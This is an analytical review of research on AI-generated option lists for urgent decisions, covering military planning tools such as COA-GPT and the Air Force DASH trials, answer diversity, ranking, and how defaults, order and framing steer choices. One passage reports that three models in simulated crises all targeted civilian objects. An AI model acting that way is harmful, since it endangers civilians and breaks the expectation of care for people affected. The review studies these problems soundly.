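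*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with human answers to the same prompts. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Sending the request to a second model therefore gives more variety than asking the first one again, but less than there was among the human answers.

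One cause of the sameness is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that raters tend to prefer the more conventional answer even when both are equally correct. A model that learns those preferences perfectly will also learn this bias. But the same paper found that fine-tuning on examples could leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

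Some sameness also comes from the problem itself. If a river has only one bridge that can carry tanks, good plans will all use it. These studies used chat requests, metaphors and similar tasks, so a commander can't use them to predict how many distinct plans a list of ten will contain.

### Prompts and training that widen the list

The largest gains come from a method that leaves some of the choices to a random number generator. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model name the main decisions that will shape an answer. The model lists several possibilities for the first decision, and the generator picks one. The model then lists possibilities for the next decision given that pick, and the process repeats until all the decisions are made. Finally, the model writes the full answer. For the river crossing, the first draw might determine which bridge takes the main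 attack, and the second what the aviation does there.

When Geng and colleagues let the model, Opus 4.8, pick "at random" from its own lists instead of using the outside random number generator, it favoured items near the middle, and variety on chat requests fell by about half. With the generator and 256 answers per request, the method produced 7.1 times the variety of repeated sampling. The next best method, simply asking for a list, needed 4.7 times as many answers to reach the same variety. Geng and colleagues counted only answers whose quality was at least 95% of the average for ordinary answers.

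These gains might not carry over fully to plans. For chat requests, Geng and colleagues measured variety with embeddings, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such measures can rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompts, for instance by telling the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Under the strongest rewording, one embedding measure more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which could have been chance. However, Geng and colleagues' method also increased the variety of settings and plots in stories and of structures in designed proteins, so its effect goes beyond wording.

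Training can also widen the range. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) counted the strategies in sets of 32 correct solutions that a small model produced for competition maths problems. Its results are in the last two rows of the table, which can be compared with each other. The first two rows each use a different measure, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Change | Task and measure | Before | After |
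|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among listed ideas (Geng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B) | 128 answers per chat request, effective number from embeddings | 2.41 | 10.08 |
| Reworded prompts (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Metaphors, effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97 to 3.99 |
| Standard training on correct answers (*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*) | 32 correct solutions, number of strategies | 1.86 | 1.74 |
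| Training that encourages exploration (*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*) | 32 correct solutions, number of strategies | 1.86 | 2.42 |

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive method, which restores some of a finished model's layers to their state before assistant training. This made the model's answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping most of them correct. The method still increased variety when the researchers also prompted the model for varied answers. A military user of a commercial chatbot can change the prompt but usually can't restore layers, because that requires access to the model's weights.

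### Filtering, ranking and waiting

A system that drafts 50 plans has to discard most of them before showing any to a hurried person. The easiest checks are mechanical, such as whether every unit has an order and whether a bridge named in the plan exists. Checking whether the plan would work is harder and requires a simulator, an expert or another model as judge. Model judges may favour model-written text. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 15 models chose alternatives to a dilemma 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had, though the dilemmas also differed.

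Ranking by score alone can bring the near-duplicates back, because versions of the same plan tend to get similar scores. Maximal marginal relevance, which *DIVERGE* (2026) uses as a baseline for varied search results, subtracts a penalty from each item's score for similarity to the items already chosen. Suppose the best plan scores 0.90. A near-copy scores 0.88 and has a similarity of 0.95 to the best plan, while a different plan scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.30. If score and similarity each have a weight of 0.5, the near-copy gets 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 and the different plan gets 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, so the different plan takes second place.

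Each of these steps takes computing time. Separate samples can run side by side, so 50 may take little longer than one if enough computers are available. Steps that build on each other must run one after another. If every step of Geng and colleagues' method takes its own call to the model, a plan with five decisions needs eight calls in a row: one to name the decisions, five to fill them in, one to combine them and one to write the plan. Longer reasoning and repeated simulation also add to the wait.

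If each minute of delay subtracts 1 point, as in the earlier airport example, two more minutes of computing are worthwhile only if they lead to a choice that is more than 2 points better. Under a hard deadline, the extra computing need only leave the person enough time to read and decide.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect of a hard deadline with a simulated conveyor belt that allowed 400 milliseconds per decision. The researchers compared a small learned program with a better scripted one that had to wait just as long before acting. The better program lost its advantage once the delay passed the deadline. Neither program was a language model and no person was involved, but the same comparison would also work for option generators. Researchers could hold back a quick list of options until a slower one was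 ready, to separate the benefit of better options from the harm of waiting for them.

### Favouring what can be scored

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, objects to how COA-GPT scores its plans. He compares the score to the body count in Vietnam, where the Pentagon treated enemy deaths as a measure of progress. Units inflated the figures, which were in any case a poor measure of the enemy's will to fight. He argues that COA-GPT's score could likewise favour a plan that destroys many enemy units over one that avoids heavy losses by moving through a gap. The score does not include morale, civilian harm or long-term consequences. The simulation also leaves out friction, the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz's term for the accidents, confusion and bad information that upset plans.

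The scoring rules support his point. If a plan loses five more friendly units and destroys five more enemy units, its score stays the same. As the paper describes them, the rules award no points for seizing the objective in itself. The score also wouldn't penalise an attack on civilians. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models of the time, and all three targeted civilian objects.

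However, COA-GPT's score has less influence than the comparison with Vietnam suggests. The language model does not train on it, and the simulation runs only after the commander has approved a plan. In the published system, the score could mislead researchers about how good the plans are, but it does not affect which plans the commander sees. The objection would be much stronger if a later version used the score to filter or rank a long list of plans, because the commander might then never see a plan that avoids battle.

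Gallitelli supports using these systems but wants better ones. He values their speed and expects COA-GPT to offer dozens of plans with different manoeuvres, where a human staff produces two or three. The research on near-duplicates gives reason to doubt that the manoeuvres would all differ. Gallitelli also proposes a successor that would attach probabilities and ranges of risk to each plan and revise its orders as the battle changes.

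The developers do not appear to have answered him directly, but they had already conceded part of his point. In 2024 Goecks and Waytowich described their simulated enemy as simplistic and planned to replace it with one that has its own intentions and strategies. That would make the battles less predictable but would not change what earns points. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, said in the Army Research Laboratory's account of the Fort Irwin trial: "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." Keeping a soldier in charge addresses the worry that a machine will make the decision, but not the worry about scoring, because a soldier can't choose a plan that the system has already filtered out.

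## Whether more options lead to better choices

The usual argument for a longer list of options is that each extra option is another chance to include a good one. The best-known evidence on this comes from three experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams spent two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the results with what people had produced without the tools.

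### What people and machines produced

The tasks came from an Air Force model that divides command into 52 decisions. DASH tested three of these. Battle managers first decide whether something should become a target, then which weapon suits it, then what else the operation needs (DefenseScoop, *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, 2025).

In DASH-1, in April 2025, teams made the first of these decisions, working out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable, from an attack to a rescue or a resupply. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with prototypes from four companies and a military coding team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time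 with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with about the same error rate. The teams used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

In the DASH-2 wargame in July, battle managers had to match weapons to targets. For each tasking, AI tools returned a ranked list of available weapon systems, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

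Other figures for DASH-2 are hard to reconcile with these. Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team running the experiments, said that the software produced 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That makes the software 120 times faster, with about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said it was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times faster, based on options per second. The officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task.

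Claude also said that the machine's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The official account described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both statements can be true, because people also propose plans that wouldn't work. The Air Force did not publish the share of human options that were viable in DASH-2. For machines, it gave a figure for only one company's tool, about 70%, which a single fix to the algorithm would have raised above 90%.

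Even at the same error rate, a longer list of options gives the person checking it more bad plans to catch. If 70% of options are viable whoever writes them, three human options include about one bad plan, while 300 machine options include about 90. The bad plans may also be hard to spot. A reviewer can quickly reject one that sends tanks on an air mission, but needs expertise to notice one that uses the wrong sensor for the weather.

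In DASH-3, held in September, people and machines proposed whole courses of action for standard problems, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and for unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best machine's options met that standard.

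| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | Software | Share judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Which actions to consider | Baseline run | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one company's tool; no figure for people |
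| DASH-3, September 2025 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

The DASH-3 comparison is between the best machine and people as a group. Six companies and a military team took part, but the Air Force gave no viability rates for the other tools. Ohlund explained another limit in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*: the company behind the 97% result had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. This is also Richards and Arrington's first reservation about the result.

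The people were also working under unusually hard conditions. They had about 20 pages of background, the same material as the software, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered parts of it. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the systems and data they knew. Many of them were close to novices at these problems, like the veteran crews at the oil pumping station fire. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how experienced planners do on familiar work, though they could easily face unfamiliar problems in a real war.

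DASH-3 also did little to test for the kind of mistake Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool could therefore have scored 97% without having to identify which sensors work through cloud.

The published figures cover the quality of the options and how long they took to produce. The Air Force has not reported which options battle managers chose from the DASH-3 lists, or whether those were the best available, so any loss from choosing a weaker option is unknown.

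Later experiments have not filled this gap. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for all three decisions, with each tool ranking its options for the next. One captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had previously taken. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) reports more and better courses of action in the second week but gives no viability rates. Henley also gives none in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a later sprint. In that article, Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. For such problems, knowing that a plan is viable is much less useful for choosing, because several plans may work but have very different drawbacks.

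The strongest sign that a list of options could improve a choice came from Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a participant in DASH-2. He told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A space-based sensor might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. One option like that could be more useful to him than 300 ways of using the RC-135. The Air Force counted solutions but did not publish how many were distinct plans or how many would have been new to the people reading them.

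### Which tools were language models

The Air Force has not named the companies or explained how their tools worked. It told the companies what the software had to produce and left the design "totally up to industry", as Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as "agentic AI", but an agent can run on many kinds of software.

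One company, the defence software firm Raft, has announced that it demonstrated two linked products at a DASH event. Intelligence Community News dates the announcement to 29 April, which suggests the event was DASH-1. One product was a platform that included large language models, and the other, StarSage, was the "decision engine". The announcement does not make clear whether a language model wrote any of the options. Raft also reported a 99% success rate, but this was for identifying and responding to hostile formations, so it can't be compared with the share of viable plans in DASH-3.

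Ohlund's comments on DASH-3 suggest that some of its tools may have used language models too. He said that his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) but remained wary, particularly of language models that had not been trained on military jargon. His comments don't establish what produced the 97% result. There is also no sign that a language model wrote the 6,000 solutions in DASH-2, and a program that combines weapons and targets by rule could easily work at that speed. The DASH results are evidence about machine-written lists in general, so a commander using a chatbot can't assume that its plans would be viable at a similar rate.

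### How many options a person can check

The eight seconds in DASH-2 were the time it took to generate the options, which someone still has to check. If a commander has ten minutes and needs two minutes to check whether each option would work, they can check only five, however long the list is.

If a commander has time to check five options, and each has an independent 50% chance of being viable, all five will fail about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The commander therefore has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that works. Lengthening the list to ten options in random order doesn't improve that chance, because the commander has no time to check the other five.

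The result is much worse if the options resemble each other. If all five are near-duplicates that succeed or fail together, the commander has only a 50% chance of finding one that works. If the five are versions of two independent plans, the chance is 75%, and with three independent plans it is 87.5%. The number of independent plans is therefore usually a better guide to the chance of success than the length of the list. Even plans that look different can share a flaw. If they all rely on infrared-guided weapons, for example, cloud could make them all fail.

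The calculation changes if the system ranks the options most likely to be viable first. Suppose it lists ten options whose chances of being viable are, in order, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The average is still 50%. The table assumes that the commander stops at the first viable option and that, when options are near-duplicates, nobody notices the flaw they share.

| List | Chance of success with one check | Chance with five checks | Average time spent checking |
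|---|---|---|---|
| Five or ten independent options, random order | 50% | 97% | 3.9 minutes |
| Near-duplicates that stand or fall together | 50% | 50% | 6 minutes |
| Ten independent options, informative ranking | 90% | 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

The ranking adds 40 percentage points for a commander with time for one check, but only three for a commander with time for five. It also saves time, which matters when every minute of delay does harm.

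A long list can be valuable if the system sorts it well. If a system could perfectly separate viable options from the rest, its first option would work unless every option it had generated was bad. The chance of that would be about 3% with five options and 0.1% with ten. The commander would benefit from the extra options without seeing them, so it can make sense to generate 300 options and show three. Showing all 300 would be much less useful, because skimming them at two seconds each would use up the ten minutes.

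A bad ranking can do more harm than a random order. If the score ignores the weather, a system might put five infrared-guided weapons at the top on a cloudy day, and every option the commander had time to check would have the same flaw. The DASH-2 tools ranked their options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. It would help to know how often the first option was viable, but the Air Force has published only the number of solutions.

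The calculation so far assumes that people notice every flaw they check for. Suppose instead that they miss one bad option in five and take the first option that passes. If 70% of the options are viable, about 8% of the plans they accept will be bad (0.06 ÷ 0.76). If 90% are viable, about 2% will be bad. The 70% and 90% figures are the viability rates before and after the suggested fix to one company's DASH-2 tool. Adding more options of the same quality would not have reduced the share of accepted plans that were bad.

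Finding the best option takes more checks than finding one that works. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and a check reveals its exact value. The best of *n* options is then worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) points on average, so each extra option adds less than the one before it. The average is 50 points for one option, 67 for two, 83 for five and 91 for ten.

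The number of options a commander should check depends on how much delay worsens the outcome. If each minute of delay subtracts 1 point, a two-minute check subtracts 2. A commander who sets the number in advance should then check six options and take the best, for an average of about 74 points after subtracting for the delay. If each minute subtracts 5 points, the best number is two. If there is a hard deadline and delay does no harm before it, the commander should check as many options as time allows. The right length for a list therefore varies between emergencies, even for the same person and system.

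### When a long list gets in the way

A long list might also lead people to choose badly, or to put off choosing, because comparing many options is hard. Psychologists call this choice overload. Most of the research is about shopping, and researchers usually test for the effect by offering some people a small selection and others a large one.

Two reviews of these experiments reached different overall results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely. Larger selections did harm in some experiments and good in others, and they tended to help people who already had clear preferences.

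Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, tried to explain this variation using 99 results from about 7,200 participants. They found four things that made overload more likely:

- The task was difficult, for example because time was short or each option had many features to compare.
- The set was complex, for example because no option was clearly better than the rest.
- People were unsure what they wanted.
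- People had to make a choice and were not just browsing.

With these factors taken into account, larger selections did have a significant overall effect. The earlier average of zero is therefore poor evidence that long lists are harmless, since it mixes conditions that produce overload with conditions that don't.

A commander choosing between ten battle plans has little time and many features to compare, and cannot simply browse. But a trained officer may know exactly what a good plan needs to achieve, and one plan may be plainly better than the others. By this account, overload should be worst for a novice facing several plans of similar quality with different strengths, and may hardly affect an expert who can see at once that eight of the ten are useless.

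The shopping experiments can't establish a maximum length for a commander's list. Many of them measured satisfaction, regret or whether people bought anything, and there is often no correct choice between two jams. Shoppers can also leave without buying and usually lose little, whereas a pilot who delays a diversion keeps using fuel. Chess has correct choices, and in the Lichess data the share of available moves that were bad mattered more than the number available. Both lines of research give a designer more reason to remove weak options than to aim for a particular number.

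### Removing options on purpose

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that shortens the list of possible actions and makes people choose from what is left. The idea comes from earlier systems that use prediction sets to help people with classification, such as identifying the disease a scan shows. Those systems offer a set of possible answers, and the person must pick from it.

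Two of the same researchers had helped develop this approach in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2023). Conformal prediction is a statistical method that builds sets of answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The set can be short when the evidence points clearly to one answer and longer when it doesn't. With ordinary advice, people have to judge when to trust the machine. A prediction set removes part of that judgment by ruling some answers out.

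The items in a prediction set are hypotheses. Straitouri and colleagues wanted to do the same for options, in tasks where each action changes the situation for the next. Their system uses an AI agent that gives every possible action a score. It rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps every action that satisfies this rule:

score + *w* ≥ 1 − ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far below the best score an action can fall and still stay in the set. The other term, *w*, is a small random boost that every action except the best one receives. Suppose there is no boost and five actions score 1, 0.94, 0.91, 0.40 and 0. The person can choose among the first three if ε is 0.10, only the first if ε is 0.05, and all five if ε is 1.

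The same ε can produce sets of different sizes. If the second-best action scored 0.60 instead of 0.94, an ε of 0.10 would leave the person with one action. People therefore get a choice when the machine scores several actions almost equally, and little or none when one action scores far above the rest.

The random boost helps the designers find a good value for ε. It makes people's average results change smoothly as ε changes, so the result at one setting helps predict the results at nearby settings. Without the boost, a tiny change in ε could add or remove an action in many situations at once. Straitouri and colleagues used this smoothness to design a search that starts with two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. It tests the middle of each, drops any range that does much worse than the best, splits the remaining ranges in half and repeats. In tests on the study's data, the search found a good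 setting with fewer games than trying evenly spaced values.

The researchers tested the system with a game about a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the fire may then spread from the others to neighbouring tiles. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily, and a burning tile goes out by itself after three steps. The aim is to have as many healthy tiles as possible when the fire ends. They recruited 1,600 people online, who each played ten games with various settings of ε. Burning tiles outside the set appeared faded, and players could not select them.

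At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, people scored 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile. They also scored 2.31% better than the machine playing alone. The person and the machine together therefore did better than either did separately, which is called complementarity. The score was a penalty for each tile that caught fire, so the 29.65% improvement means roughly 30% less forest lost, not 30% more saved.

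Most of that gain came from the machine. The two percentages imply that the machine alone lost about 28% less forest than unaided people did. People choosing within the set did slightly better than the machine. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers identified the best range of settings after seeing the results for all of them, which can make a small gain look larger than it is.

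When ε is 0, people almost always have to copy the machine, and when it is 1, they are free to ignore it. The designers can choose either extreme, so the best setting should do at least as well on average as the better of the two. This holds only if they find the best setting, and only for people and situations like those they tested.

The machine in this study was a small neural network, not a language model, and had learned the game by playing it 150,000 times. The players were members of the public, and the paper describes no time limit on their moves. Straitouri and colleagues call the one they used a toy game and say the method needs testing on real tasks. The study shows that a shorter list can improve a series of choices, but it did not measure whether a shorter list also helps people decide in time.

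The wildfire study also tested something stricter than an ordinary option generator, because players could choose only from the set they were given. A pilot who gets a list of two airports can still fly to a third, but a player who knew of a better tile outside the set could not choose it. Under the same restriction, the experienced pilot in the earlier example could not choose airport A if it was missing from the list, even though she would have thought of it herself.

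That restriction did little harm in the game, where the machine was much better than most players and had access to the whole board. In a real emergency, people often know things the system doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues mention what a doctor learns from talking to a patient. If the patient reports an allergy that isn't in the records, the system may have given the right treatment a low score and removed it. A system could instead show the short set first and leave the other actions available, but the study didn't test that version, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on restricting people to the set.

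The method would be harder to use with a language model than in the game, because the method needs a fixed list of separate actions and a score for each one. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that a language model trained for this kind of task could supply the scores. But a model that writes battle plans in prose has no complete list of possible plans to score, so it could only narrow down the plans it had already written.

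The wildfire system also kept ε the same throughout each game. Straitouri and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the situation, and a designer could also adjust it to the time left. A commander with ten minutes might see five plans, while one with four minutes might see only two. Those two plans would need to differ from each other, but the rule doesn't ensure that because it uses only scores.

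## How the composition and wording of the list steer the choice

Two lists of the same length can lead the same person to different choices. Including a weak option can make a stronger one look better. People also respond to which option comes first, which one the system has preselected, and whether the same plan is described as "saving 200" or "losing 400". Most of the evidence comes from shoppers and students, and little of it involves time limits. The studies that set a time limit suggest that hurry weakens effects that depend on comparing options and strengthens the effects of cues that people can take in at a glance.

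### Middle options and decoys

The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is the middle one. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When a second group could also choose a third camera at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and only 22% the cheapest. Among people who chose one of the original two, the $240 camera's share rose from 50% to 72%. Similarly, a flood manager deciding whether to evacuate one street or a district might lean towards the district if the list also includes "evacuate the whole town".

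A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others on the list, but not clearly worse than the rest. Adding a decoy makes the option that beats it more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46%.

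Both effects shrink when people have less time. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes an experiment in which Pettibone gave groups of people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at three options with two features each. The less time people had, the more evenly they spread their choices. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains this by assuming that people compare options in pairs. With little time they make fewer comparisons, so their choices become more random, which weakens the decoy's influence without making the choices better.

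Language models could create decoys by accident, because their lists often contain near-duplicates. If a list includes a northern attack, a southern attack and a slightly worse version of the southern attack, the worse version may make the original southern attack look better than the northern one. When two similar options are about equally good, they tend instead to split the support that one of them would have had alone, which is known as the similarity effect. Merging near-duplicates before anyone reads the list would avoid both problems.

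*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that these shifts in preference can be sensible for someone who can't calculate exactly what each option is worth. If a shop stocks a normal range of cameras, an uncertain buyer can get some idea from the range of what a reasonable camera costs. But if a model made up all three plans, the flood manager learns little from the fact that one falls between the other two.

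### Defaults and order

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A system can turn a recommendation into a default, for example by carrying out the recommended plan when a countdown ends.

The best-known experiment, by Johnson and Goldstein, asked people whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default, 79% when there was no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) point out in *The Limits of Defaults* that later studies have had very mixed results and some defaults have backfired. They suspected that the time people had to decide explained some of the variation between studies.

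In two experiments, people imagined giving a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. One answer was already selected, and people had either two seconds or as long as they liked to change it. This default had a large effect with the two-second limit and little or no clear effect without a limit. In a further experiment with 637 people, a short limit strengthened the default's effect even for people who didn't know their time was limited.

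People without a time limit took only about six seconds on average, so a few more seconds were enough to weaken the default's effect. However, the choice was a yes-or-no question about 10 cents, and nobody has shown how many minutes a commander would need to overcome the influence of a preselected battle plan. Some people with the two-second limit may also have kept the default because they had no time to change it. That would be a serious problem for a system that acts on its default when time runs out, because a commander who hasn't responded may agree with the plan or may still be reading it.

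The order of the options can also matter more under time pressure. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 students choose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble of equal average value. One option appeared half a second before the other. With a one-second limit, students took the gamble 54% of the time when it appeared first and 41% when it appeared second.

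A half-second head start is large when the time limit is one second, but the first plan in a list of battle plans also gets a head start, because people read it well before they reach the fifth. If a system can't rank the plans reliably, it could shuffle the order for each user so that they aren't all pushed towards the same arbitrarily placed first plan.

### Gains and losses

In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The question had two versions, which described the same outcomes in different words. When the wording gave the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When it gave the number of deaths, so that the certain programme meant 400 people would die,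 78% chose the gamble.

Gong and colleagues tested a version of this with money in an earlier experiment with 26 students. For example, a student with 60 yuan could gamble on a 25% chance of keeping it all or take a sure option, described as either "keep 15 yuan" or "lose 45 yuan". The loss wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 13 percentage points when there was no time limit and by 74 points when students had one second to decide.

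| Experiment | What the researchers measured | No time limit | Short limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, 119 people | Donated when that was the default / when it was not | 50% / 57% | 73% / 31% (2 seconds) |
| White and colleagues, 222 people | Donated when that was the default / when it was not | 74% / 57% | 86% / 32% (2 seconds) |
| Gong and colleagues, 26 people | Gambled when the certain option was a loss / a gain | 49% / 36% | 85% / 11% (1 second) |

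The 74-point gap is probably larger than a deadline usually produces. In the students' second experiment, where the options appeared one after the other, the time limit did not significantly increase the overall effect of the wording. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* also found that a short deadline made people choose safer options when the choice involved gains and riskier ones when it involved losses, but it notes that other studies have found the opposite or no effect.

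Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, tracked the eyes of 40 students doing a similar task and again found a larger wording effect with a one-second limit. Under the limit, students looked first at the information that best predicted their reward and stopped looking sooner, so they had less time to take in anything that might have changed their minds. The researchers offer this as an alternative to the common explanation that people react emotionally to the wording and need time to correct that reaction by reasoning.

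If emotion is to blame, hurried people mainly need more time, but a better layout might help if the problem is what they see first. Each plan could begin with both figures, such as "200 live, 400 die", although these experiments didn't test that. A model that writes each plan separately may describe one in lives saved and another in lives lost. A fixed template would prevent that and make the plans quicker to compare.

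### Suggestions, and the facts shown beside each option

A system can also steer people by drawing attention to one option. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*, studied this with a game in which players choose a basket of prizes. Players know what each kind of prize is worth, but they must give up points to see how many of each kind a basket holds. The game has no clock, but every look reduces the final score, which works much like a penalty for delay.

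In some rounds of the game in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), players started with a random suggestion of one of six baskets and saw its most plentiful prize for free. In others, they chose from five baskets and were then offered a sixth. Players took the early suggestion 37% of the time and the late one 34% of the time, while a random choice among six baskets would match the suggestion 17% of the time. Some of the difference is reasonable, since the free information could show that the basket was good. But the suggestions hardly changed average scores, which were 171 points without a suggestion, 172 with an early one and 171 with a late one.

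A default helped players more in another version of the game, where it was the basket with the most prizes in total, which was often a good choice. The share of players who took that basket rose from 51% to 88% when it was the default, and the average score rose from 161 to 175. Steering people towards an option helps them when there is a good reason to recommend it.

The choice of facts to display can be just as valuable. In a third version, the game revealed six numbers at the start of every round. Players averaged 163 points when the game picked all six at random, and 174 when it picked three at random and the other three using a model of how people make decisions. A list of battle plans also has room for only a few facts about each plan. Showing the fuel margin might help a hurried commander more than another paragraph on strategy.

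*Do Nudges Reduce Disparities* (2021) found that consumers with less knowledge of a subject or weaker numeracy responded more to many kinds of nudge. Good nudges narrowed the gap between them and better-informed consumers, while bad ones widened it. If this carries over to emergencies, novices would benefit most from a well-designed list and be harmed most by a badly designed one.

Cherep and colleagues gave the same game to eight language models, which were often easier to steer than people. The models took the early suggestion between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini took the default basket almost every time the game offered it. Late suggestions had less consistent effects, and two models took them less often than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove the problem. All eight models are now old,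 so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The finding is still a reason to test any model that ranks options, because labeling an option "preferred", for example, might affect the ranking.

### Adding a third way to a two-way choice

Emergencies often seem to leave only two choices, and a model may be able to suggest a third. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* tested this with MoralAltDataset, which contains 307 two-option dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 on situations an AI system might face. The researchers added a compromise and a reframed option to each dilemma. The compromise keeps an important aim from each side through a definite trade-off. The reframed option changes the problem, for example by bringing in someone nobody had considered.

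Suppose a mayor has one set of pumps and must protect either a hospital or a power station. A compromise might be to protect the hospital until staff have moved the patients upstairs, then send the pumps to the power station. A reframed option might be to borrow pumps from the next town.

People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 language models then judged each dilemma. The table shows how often the final choice was one of the two added options.

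| Who chose | When people wrote the added options | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority choice) | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| Eight other closed models, average | 45% | 86% |
| Six open models, average | 35% | 75% |
| All 15 models, average | 41% | 82% |

People chose an added option 60% of the time, which is only a modest preference, since choosing at random from the four options would give 50%. The preference came from the compromises, which people chose in 35% to 38% of dilemmas. They chose reframed options about as often as chance would predict. The compromises were supposed to satisfy both sides, so people may have chosen them because they were better, and the result isn't clear evidence of the compromise effect.

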